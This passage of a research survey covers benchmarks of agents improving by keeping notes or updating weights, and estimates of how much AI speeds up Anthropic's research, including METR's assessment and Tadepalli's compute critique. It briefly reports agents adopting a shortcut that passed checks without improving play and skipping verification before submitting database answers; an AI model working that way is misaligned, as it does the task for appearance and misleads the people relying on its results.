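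After the training games, the same model has up to 50 calls to study them and edit the files. Stockfish at full skill has already graded each of the agent's moves as fine, an inaccuracy, a mistake or a blunder. If the automatic checks keep rejecting the new files, the old ones stay in place.

The researchers test every version of the files on 24 held-out games, half against opponents of skill 3 to 8 and half against an opponent of skill 12. The score is the percentage of points won, where a draw earns half a point and an unfinished game counts as a loss.

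Several agents wrote chess engines in their files. Claude Fable 5 wrote one from scratch, then revised it after making mistakes. After an error exposed its king, it added a search for moves that get out of check. After throwing away winning positions, it changed how the engine handled repeated positions, which can lead to a draw. GPT-5.6 Sol began its notes with an instruction to run its own engine as the first action of every game.

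### Gain per dollar

Singh and colleagues define *plasticity* as the gain in held-out score per unit of learning cost:

plasticity = (S_T − S₀) / C_T,

where S₀ is the score before any learning, S_T is the score after T rounds, and C_T is the total cost of learning up to that point. The cost covers the training games and the reviews, including rejected edits, but not the held-out games.

Suppose an agent's score rises from 20 to 50 after $600 of learning. Its plasticity is 30/600, or 50 points per $1,000. If it spends another $600 without improving, its plasticity falls to 25 points per $1,000, although it gained the original 30 points just as efficiently. The result therefore depends on when the researchers stop the run.

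To avoid this, they fit an S-shaped curve to the scores and find the first version of the files at which the curve has made 90% of its total rise. They divide the gain up to that version by the cost of reaching it. If the invented agent's curve rises by 30 points in total and reaches 27 of them after $450, this *plasticity to saturation* is 60 points per $1,000, however long the agent continues afterward. An agent gets zero if 90% of its fitted rise is less than 10 points. Because the curve cannot fall, the measure can miss a late collapse in scores.

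Plasticity also depends on what companies charge. If a company halved its prices, its model's plasticity would double without the model learning anything more.

### Which agents improved

Three models made large gains in the main chess condition. The table also shows their plasticity to saturation, calculated from chess, Go and Hex combined.

| Model | Chess score before learning | Average over the last five versions | Points per $1,000, three games |
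|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.5% | 73.3% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.4% | 233 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | near 0% | 36.9% | 298 |

Fable had the highest final score but was much less efficient than the other two. Sol gained about as much as Fable in chess, but it started so low that it finished below Fable's starting score. Final scores alone would not have shown that Sol learned anything.

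Each starting score comes from only 12 games, so chance could easily move it by 10 points or more. If the games are independent, the rises for Fable and Opus 5 are about 2.4 and 3 times their standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that these two agents improved. But each model went through the process only once in each condition, and a second attempt might have produced quite different files and scores.

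Several of the other five models stayed close to their starting scores, and a few got worse. Claude Opus 4.8 improved mainly in an easier version of the test, where its score rose from 0% to 19.0%.

Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. In Go on a 5×5 board, for example, Fable rose from 20% to 80% against opponents of the usual strength and from 0% to 50% against a stronger one. Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, was an exception. Sol rose from 40% to 77.5% against the usual opponents and from 28.1% to 78.1% against a stronger one. Each of these tests stays within one game, so they do not show whether anything an agent learned in chess would help it at Go.

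Learning was also unstable. Opus 4.8 improved in Hex, but its score in Go fell from 40% to between 10% and 25% in the last few rounds. Opus 5 improved substantially in Go until the final round, when it made an error in one of its tools and its score dropped sharply.

The researchers also ran 40 rounds of NetHack, a long dungeon game in which the player sees only part of each level, with ten new games in each round. Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 in the first three rounds to about 5,800 in the last five. Easier games in the later rounds are unlikely to explain the rise, because five other models played the same games and their scores changed little or fell. Sol, the most efficient learner on the board games, was one of the models whose scores fell. Plasticity therefore describes a model on a particular task, and the ranking from the board games may not hold on other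 tasks.

A few lucky games can account for most of a NetHack average. After ten rounds, Opus 5.5 averaged about 9,000 points, but 69% of its total came from three of its ten games. The size of an agent's library of tool code was a poor predictor of its score. After the same number of rounds, Opus 5 had written three times as much tool code as Opus 5.5 but averaged only about 1,900 points.

### Missing, unused and inadequate notes

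To find out why agents kept making mistakes, Singh and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro read the saved games alongside the files each agent had at the time. It sorted every mistake into one of three groups:

- no file covered the problem
- a file covered it, but the agent did not use the file
- the agent used a file that covered it and made the mistake anyway.

Gemini had to judge whether a file covered a mistake based on the file's contents rather than its name. Gemini's claim that an agent had used a file counted only if the logs showed that the agent had read or run it.

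Several of the weaker learners rarely used what they had written. Across both chess conditions, GPT-5.6 Luna did not use a saved file on about 98% of the moves where one was relevant. The figure was 87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 51% for Claude Opus 4.6, 28% for GPT-5.5, and only 2% to 6% for Fable, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sol. These last four made less than half as many mistakes per move as the others, and 83% to 99% of their mistakes came while they were using a relevant file.

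Agents that used their files more often did not always play better. In Go, the share of moves on which Opus 4.8 used a file and made no identified mistake rose from roughly 60% to 93%, but its score fell. Its files may have helped with moves that did not decide the game.

Some files failed for reasons that a reader can easily see. GPT-5.5 had repeatedly lost material by capturing a certain pawn too early, so it added rules against the capture. But it had also saved a list of prepared opening moves, and its program checked the list before applying the rules. In the last round, the program still chose the capture, and GPT-5.5 lost the game.

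Luna's notes came to include a worse lesson, which was to play the first move in the list of legal moves without comparing any others. Luna had lost some earlier games because it ran out of model calls, and the lesson was a response to that problem. It played this way on 65% of its moves in the final held-out games, and in one game it gave away a knight. The note passed the automatic checks, which did not test whether it improved Luna's play.

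Other lessons worked but were very narrow. Sol lost a training game after a bad queen move on its third turn, and added that exact position to a list of moves to avoid. Two rounds later, the position came up in a held-out game and Sol played a better move. When the researchers removed the entry, the engine chose the bad move again, so the entry caused the change. The entry could help only in that exact position.

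Apart from this small ablation, the analysis is observational, so a model that uses its files often may just be better at chess or at following instructions. Gemini's judgements could also be wrong, and Gemini was one of the players it was judging. Singh and colleagues suggest removing files, replacing them or forcing agents to use them. Giving one model's files to another would also help, by showing whether Luna's poor results came from what it wrote in its files or from how it used them.

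### What people supplied

Nobody edited the agents' files, but people chose the games, the strength of the opponents, the number of rounds and the budget for each review. They also wrote the harness and the prompts, in which they told the agents to build tools, keep a list of past failures and link every new file to at least one of those failures. People also set the limit of 64 calls, which affected what the agents learned. Programs that could play several moves per call had an advantage under this limit, and it led Luna to its harmful shortcut.

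In chess, an engine far stronger than the opponents gave the agents feedback on their moves, much as a teacher would. In Go and Hex, the feedback came from simple rules and covered facts such as captures or a missed immediate win. Some agents improved in those games too, so learning did not always require expert grading. NetHack agents received no grading of individual actions, but they had a guide written by experts and started with Claude Code or Codex, the agent harnesses made by Anthropic and OpenAI.

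Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the value of experience from the value of the extra computation that the agents spent on their files. The study lacks a control in which agents can revise their files with the same budget but get no feedback from games. This matters in chess because language models already know a lot about how chess engines work. Sol wrote its engine after the first batch of training games, and it could perhaps have written a similar one without playing. Its held-out score kept rising until round 12, but the later gains could have come from studying mistakes or from having more time to program. Fable's repairs after particular errors are better evidence of learning from experience, though they do not show how many points that learning added.

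### Practising an obscure board game

Chess is also one of the best-documented games in the world. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from the research group Epoch AI, uses a board game obscure enough that models were unlikely to have memorized how to play it well. A model plays the opening part of the game ten times, taking notes as it goes, and can complete up to 21 objectives each time. Only the better of its last two attempts counts. In a control condition, the model gets just two attempts and has to score as highly as it can from the start. The difference between the two results measures how much the extra practice helped.

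In July 2026, Epoch AI found very little evidence of learning over as many as 30 attempts. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives with ten attempts than with two in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two or three. The larger gains came from newer models, which suggests that developers had made their models better at learning from notes. But Epoch AI had also changed the prompt and some of the rules, which may explain some of the improvement.

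Epoch AI changed one rule directly in response to what a model had learned. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI. The best human player had also used the card. Epoch AI accepted that this was a legitimate strategy but banned the card because it let players bypass many of the skills the benchmark was supposed to test.

### Learning in the weights

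An agent can also learn by changing its weights between tasks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The model worked through 109 tasks across a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The researchers scored its first attempts at each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

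The agent kept records of past attempts in its prompt to learn through context, and used a form of reinforcement learning to update its weights, making the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. The researchers also tested both methods together, so this was a factorial test in which the system produced both kinds of change.

| | No past attempts in the prompt | Past attempts in the prompt |
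|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Weights updated | 37.0% | 51.6% |

Putting past attempts in the prompt added 20.6 points by itself, and updating the weights by itself added 8.2. Together they added 22.8, which is 6.0 less than the sum of the separate gains, so the agent seems to have learned much of the same thing from both. The extra 2.2 points from also updating the weights could be due to chance, but updating the weights raised the average under all four rules tested for choosing which attempts to keep.

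Context may have done better than updating the weights partly because there was little experience to learn from. Three of the settings had only 21 or 22 tasks, and in the database setting, which had 44, updating the weights did about as well as context. The training method also made a large difference. The score fell to 27.1% with another method, in which the model learned to imitate a copy of itself that had seen a successful attempt or feedback. People chose both training methods, so even an agent that retrains itself without supervision depends on how well its developers designed the update.

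The two kinds of learning also had different side effects. With past attempts in its prompt, the agent looked up less information and finished sooner, but on the database tasks it increasingly submitted answers without first running a query to check them. Adding the weight updates restored much of the checking.

All of these tasks came from unchanging settings, which suit an agent that relies on records of its past work. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared ways for a similar model to learn three unrelated subjects in turn. With a method that rewrites the prompt, the model quickly improved at answering financial questions but lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. With a method that updates the weights while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour, it finished at or above its starting score on all three subjects.

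### Does ordinary work teach an agent anything?

Researchers designed most of these experiments so that earlier tasks would help with later ones. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) instead ran standard tasks for office assistants and programmers twice, once in a fresh session and once in a long session with up to 39 other tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate in both kinds of session, while DeepSeek v4 Pro was 5.9 points less accurate on average in the long ones. All three produced 20% to 60% less output in the long sessions. Claude and GPT had therefore learned to work with less effort, but none of the three agents solved more tasks.

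When agents reused their earlier work, they also reused its mistakes. In one long session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then used it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Runs that used scripts with such fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. The tasks may have differed in other ways, so the fixed limits may not explain the whole gap.

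A more elaborate memory does not necessarily help. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each agent with and without its accumulated experience and calculated

normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

An agent that scores 40 without experience and 55 with it, on a test with a maximum of 100, has a normalized gain of 25%. The best agent tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history left in the prompt, had a gain of 25.4%. When the same model kept a notepad instead, the gain was 18.2%, presumably because the notes left out something useful.

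Developers can train a model to make better use of its experience. Froger and colleagues trained one copy of a model on sequences of six tasks at the end of a long session, and rewarded its work on each task partly for how well the later tasks went. They trained a second copy on the same kind of tasks one at a time. On programming tasks, which neither copy had practised, accuracy was lower in long sessions than in fresh ones by 6.0 points for the first copy and 21.9 points for the second. The smaller loss came from developer iteration, because the researchers chose this training and installed the result, even though the model would do its later learning without them.

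## How much of a laboratory's faster progress comes from its AI?

When engineers at an AI laboratory use the current model to build the next one, people still choose most of the changes, so the gain is mainly developer iteration. But the model may write the code, run the experiments and suggest some of the ideas, which may let the engineers make many more changes in a year. *AI uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the output of human researchers.

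*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a strict version of this definition. An uplift of 4 would mean that the company is indifferent between having its AI and instead having staff who do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Anthropic had indicated that a fourfold uplift matched its experience with its Mythos model. Redwood Research considers an uplift that large very unlikely on the strict definition.

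### What the companies count

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Its engineers had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. This describes how the model helped, but not how much time it saved, which could have been a few days or six months.

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic announced in 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic later reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September, and that code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

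Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This estimate calls for caution because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and one AI reviewer in the Red Queen experiments accepted AI-written papers far more readily than human-written ones.

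Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it measures Claude's share of projects, not how much Claude has increased the laboratory's output. If researchers complete 74 projects a year and Claude then leads 26 more, Claude's share is 26% and output has risen by 35%. But if the researchers could have completed all 100 projects themselves, and handed 26 to Claude without starting anything new, Claude's share is still 26% and output has not risen. The true gain could also be well above 35%, because Claude helps with the projects that people lead.

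### From lines of code to research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures quantity and not quality. A model may need more lines than a person for the same function. Engineers may also ask for code that was not worth writing when they had to type it themselves.

Code output can grow much more than research speeds up. Code per engineer rose from 8 times to over 45 times earlier levels within a quarter, although the two figures use slightly different baselines. Anthropic's August risk report still put its research speed-up at less than a factor of two, according to Benzinga (2026).

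The amount of code written may still be somewhat informative. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated what eight times as much code would imply if each line were as useful as before. In every economic model he tried, the uplift from coding agents was above 2. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

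A simple case shows how much depends on the assumption about quality. Let research output be

code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3),

so that coding accounts for about a third of what matters. Eight times as much useful code then doubles research output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. If only three times as much of the code is useful, output rises by 44%. The count of lines is the same in both cases.

### Asking the staff

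A company can also ask its researchers how much AI helps them. Anthropic did this for its February 2026 risk report, in which it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected to how the questions were framed. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model.

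Anthropic used this survey to argue that its AI could not yet do something, so the survey's flaws do not necessarily exaggerate uplift. Estimates of time saved have a worse record. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers completed some randomly chosen tasks with AI and others without it. They estimated afterwards that AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but their tasks had taken 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

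That result is out of date. In METR's 2026 update, programmers from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones in 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. But the experiment tended to miss the programmers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI, because people who rely on AI are reluctant to work without it. METR thinks the speed-up for those programmers and tasks could be much higher.

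METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this difficulty by giving every participant an AI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

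This is better evidence than a survey because it measures what people accomplished instead of how fast they felt they were working. But it covers only one task, with an obvious measure of success, and compares one AI with another. It cannot show how long the task would have taken without AI, or whether a faster script would have helped release a better model sooner.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

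Another approach is to start from the laboratory's rate of progress and ask what could have changed it, as METR did in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although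 Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR saw the benchmark scores of unreleased models but did not try the models itself. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. That date matters because, for months before the public hears of a model, employees can use it to help build its successor.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing everything would therefore have let outsiders check the reasoning, but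 might not have settled the matter.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. METR found that Anthropic's models had risen on this scale 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

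The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

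Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He argues that the public models alone could still fit a single jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged rate.

METR judges overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation, and faster progress on questions with clear answers may not mean equally fast progress on open-ended work.

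### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. New training methods may be one of them. Epoch AI had linked an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities to the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress having become easier, for instance through reinforcement learning.

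Training compute is the other obvious candidate explanation. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had considered whether a one-off increase in training compute could explain Anthropic's jump in the spring of 2026. Training compute can explain an acceleration only if it grows faster than before. A laboratory that quadruples its training compute every year may make rapid progress, but that steady growth would not make its progress faster in the third year than in the second. METR had Anthropic's internal figures for training compute in each area of training, and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

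That finding rules out one explanation but doesn't establish that AI is the right one. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Readers therefore cannot recompute the 80% figure, which makes it a little like Lenat's estimate that he deserved 60% of the credit for EURISKO's tournament win. The 80% figure is much better supported, though, because outside evaluators saw the data.

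METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers saw early signs that this might change. Most of the acceleration METR credits to AI is therefore faster developer iteration rather than Claude improving itself.

The same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August risk report. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evidence was clearer inside the company than outside it. In the public version of the report, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet made its research faster "by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was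 just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, since nobody can measure the quantity well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Benzinga reported that Anthropic had also become less confident because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to show further gains.

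### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have more than doubled the researchers' speed, because progress also depends on computing power. Economists handle such problems with *growth accounting*. They write output as a product of inputs, each raised to some exponent, and take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. Each input's contribution to growth is then its exponent times the increase in its logarithm.

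Cotra applies this kind of reasoning in two steps. The first separates better methods from bigger training runs:

capability = algorithmic efficiency × training compute.

If training compute and efficiency each used to supply half of the growth, and compute keeps growing as before, efficiency has to grow three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double. If efficiency used to supply two thirds, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

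The second step concerns how researchers find these improvements. They need labor to think of ideas and write the code, and R&D compute, the computing power for experiments, to test them. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is

√(labor × R&D compute).

If R&D compute stays the same, discovering things two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labor. Easy improvements also run out sooner when researchers find them faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra guesses, with great uncertainty, that the present uplift is about 10, and informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about 12.

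The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it seems. Self-reports have been badly wrong before, and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If the acceleration is 1.4, as in METR's estimate that includes all developers, efficiency needs to grow only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as before, and the labor required is 2.6 to 3.2 times the old amount, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The calculation also assumes R&D compute stayed the same, but Anthropic may well have increased it.

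### Tadepalli's reply

On 28 November, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that AI deserves less than half of the credit. METR had ruled out training compute, but R&D compute is a separate input. The argument goes as follows:

1. The rate of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Tadepalli takes this model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.
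2. AI multiplies the researchers' effective labor by some factor K.
3. Each unit of R&D compute is now more valuable, because the researchers have more ideas to test on it. The laboratory therefore adds compute until that has grown by K too.
4. Progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. In logarithms, labor supplies 55% of this gain and compute 45%.
5. If METR's 80% includes both effects, AI's share of the acceleration is 0.55 × 80 = 44 points and compute's share is 0.45 × 80 = 36. The other 20 points belong to other causes.

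Step 3 follows from cost-benefit reasoning. In this model, the extra progress from one more unit of compute is proportional to (labor / R&D compute)^0.55. If AI quadruples labor, an additional unit of compute yields 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as much progress as before. A laboratory that thought its last experiment was just worth the money will now want to run more, and the yield returns to its old level only when compute has also quadrupled.

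This changes the implied uplift as well as the division of credit. Doubling software progress through labor alone requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, but an uplift of 2 is enough if compute keeps pace. A staff estimate of 12 would then be hard to believe, because an uplift of 12 with twelve times the compute would make software progress twelve times as fast. Either the staff are overestimating how much AI helps them or compute has lagged well behind the uplift.

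It also weakens an inference that Davidson drew from METR's assessment. He concluded that more labor had roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of compute, which would count against economists who expect experiments to become the bottleneck early. If Anthropic was adding compute all along, the episode provides little evidence about what happens when compute stays fixed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks for the next year, but that finding may also depend on Anthropic being able to buy more compute.

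The size of the acceleration is in doubt, as well as AI's share of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 90% of the old rate, and AI accounts for 72 of those 90 percentage points using METR's share or 40 using Tadepalli's. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the increase is 40%, and the same shares give 32 and 18 points. METR's figure under the lower estimate (32) is therefore smaller than Tadepalli's under the higher one (40).

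### Did compute really keep pace?

The argument depends most heavily on step 3, which infers the growth of R&D compute from what the company had reason to do. Suppose compute grew by K^f, where f is 1 if it fully kept pace and 0 if it did not respond at all. AI's share of the gain from labor and compute together is then

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45f).

| f | Growth in R&D compute if AI quadruples labor | AI's share |
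|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 71% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 80% |
| 0 | none | 100% |

If METR's 80% describes labor alone and R&D compute is one of the other causes, f can be no higher than about 0.3. At that value, compute would account for the entire remaining 20%, leaving nothing for new training methods.

Compute might lag for several reasons. In the model, each unit of compute costs the same as the last, but a laboratory has to buy scarce chips or take them from customers and final training runs. If the cost of each extra unit rose about 2.5 times with each doubling of R&D compute, f would fall to 0.3. The laboratory might also need time to reassign chips. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli considers both possibilities and finds a lag of this size implausible because laboratories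 constantly review their allocation of compute.

The exponents are open to question too. If labor had an exponent of 0.9, AI would get 72 of METR's 80 points even if f were 1. But in this model, a company that spends its research budget efficiently divides it between staff and compute in proportion to their exponents. Barlark reports that Tadepalli cites Epoch AI's estimates that staff cost less than R&D compute, and argues from them that labor's exponent should if anything be below 0.55. This check is reasonable, although salaries may understate what scarce researchers are worth to the company.

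If labor and compute cannot easily replace each other, a different kind of formula would be needed. Under the formula above, AI's share would reach 85% if the cost of an extra unit quadrupled with each doubling of compute. Barlark reports that Tadepalli's figure is under 75% if costs rise just as steeply but labor and compute are poor substitutes. One Anthropic researcher told METR in an interview that they were limited by ideas and compute and no longer by code, which fits poor substitution better than easy substitution.

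Anthropic's spending figures show that the company could have expanded its experiments, but not that it did so faster than before. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This total includes computing for customers and for final training runs. As with training compute, steady fourfold annual growth in R&D compute would already have supported the earlier rate of progress, so only growth above that trend can help explain the acceleration.

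### Should AI get credit for the compute it made worthwhile?

METR's 80% may be defensible even if Tadepalli is right about the compute. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI had made them worth running, without AI it would have had neither the extra labor nor the extra compute. Barlark describes this as Tadepalli's own charitable reading of METR's figure.

People who ask about AI's share may be asking different questions, so several answers are possible. Suppose AI doubles effective labor, the laboratory doubles its R&D compute, and software progress doubles.

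| Situation | Progress, compared with the old rate | Share of the gain credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have the AI, but R&D compute stays at its old level | 1.46 times | 46% |
| Researchers lose the AI, but the laboratory keeps the extra compute | 1.37 times | 63% |
| Researchers lose the AI, and the laboratory gives up the extra compute | the old rate | 100% |

Tadepalli's 55% is the average of the first two shares, which makes it the Shapley share from the earlier discussion of dividing credit. It suits somebody who wants to know how much of the gain came through the researchers' work and how much through the machines that ran their experiments. The first row is useful to a regulator considering a limit on R&D compute, because it shows how much of the gain would remain under the limit. The last row shows what would have happened without AI assistance, but only if the AI was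 the sole reason for the extra compute.

That condition is doubtful for Anthropic. Todd estimates that the company's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, which gives it more money for compute. Anthropic could have spent some of that money on additional experiments even if Claude had not helped its researchers. Although the money came from customers paying for Claude, this is commercial success rather than AI uplift. The second row applies to any compute that the company would have bought anyway.

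A record of Anthropic's R&D compute since March 2024, with the reasons for each large increase, would narrow the range considerably. Anthropic has proposed that laboratories publish how they allocate compute. But during METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its own compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

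## What would show that improvement is recursive?

An agent that keeps useful notes, or a laboratory whose engineers rely on AI, can improve for months without getting any better at improving. Claims about self-improvement often mix up three statements:

- The system got better.
- The system made itself better.
- The system got better at making itself better.

Improvement is *recursive* when a gain also makes the improver better at producing the next gain. A higher score on a held-out test is enough to show that a system got better. To show that it made itself better, evaluators also need a record of who proposed, evaluated, selected and applied the changes. Neither kind of evidence shows whether the improver has changed. Liu and colleagues point out that a system can keep producing better agents while updating them by a fixed procedure.

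The note-keeping agent from the first section improved itself. Its improvement would have been recursive if some of its notes were about how to take notes and made its later notes more useful, but not if it still wrote notes in June the way it did in January.

AlphaZero is a harder case because its learning rule never changed, but each better network helped to produce the next one. That is recursive in a limited sense, though each training run produced a very strong player of only one board game. How much a recursive loop matters depends on how strong the feedback is and how long it lasts.

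### Comparing an older improver with a newer one

The direct test varies only the improver. Evaluators give an older and a newer improver the same starting agent, budget and fresh tasks. After a fixed number of rounds, they score the resulting agents, or *descendants*, on held-out tasks and compare the gains.

Suppose a January improver and a June improver each work ten times on copies of an agent that scores 40. The copies average 48 after the January improver's changes and 52 after the June improver's. The gains are 8 and 12 points, so the newer improver is 1.5 times as productive on this agent. If final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 1.8, so ten runs each are barely enough to distinguish the two improvers.

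The shared starting agent matters because the historical record can be misleading. In actual use, the June improver would have worked on the June agent, which might already score 60, and might have added only 6 points. The drop in gains from 8 points to 6 would make the improver seem to have got worse, when in fact the remaining tasks were harder.

If an agent is its own improver, evaluators can have the June agent edit a copy of the January agent. The transfer test with hyperagents was similar, since meta agents from earlier tasks improved a grader that was new to them. METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 applied a version of the test to people working with an AI, although they improved a training script rather than the AI's successor.

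A win for the newer improver doesn't show who improved it. It would also win if engineers had rewritten its instructions or replaced its language model with a better one. The test therefore needs a log of changes to the improver itself.

A small experiment in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* shows which other controls are useful. A program learned an unknown yes-or-no rule by questioning a teacher, and a query program chose the questions. Partway through, the researchers changed which inputs were common. They then compared a frozen query program, one that kept and revised its earlier improvements, and one that searched for improvements from scratch. In one setting, all three asked 12 questions and ended with a perfect rule, so the researchers measured the average share of inputs whose answers were already certain during the questioning.

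| Query program | Average share already certain |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 9.4% |
| New search from scratch | 45.5% |
| Earlier improvements kept and revised | 49.7% |

The revised program scored 40 points higher than the frozen one, but a new search that inherited nothing achieved 36 of those points. A simple greedy rule did better than the revised program and used less computation. Comparing the revised program only with the frozen one would have made the inherited improvements look far more valuable than they were.

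### When gains sustain themselves

A better improver may still produce smaller gains, because the easiest improvements usually come first. If each round makes the improver 1.5 times as productive but the next improvements twice as hard to find, each gain will be 0.75 times the last one, and the gains will shrink toward zero even though the improvement is recursive.

Let r be the size of each gain divided by the size of the one before. If the first gain is g and r is below 1, all the gains together add up to

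g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r).

A first gain of 10 points therefore leads to a total gain of 20 points when r is 0.5. When r is 1, every round adds 10 points, and when r exceeds 1, each gain is larger than the last.

| r | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 100.0 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | no limit |

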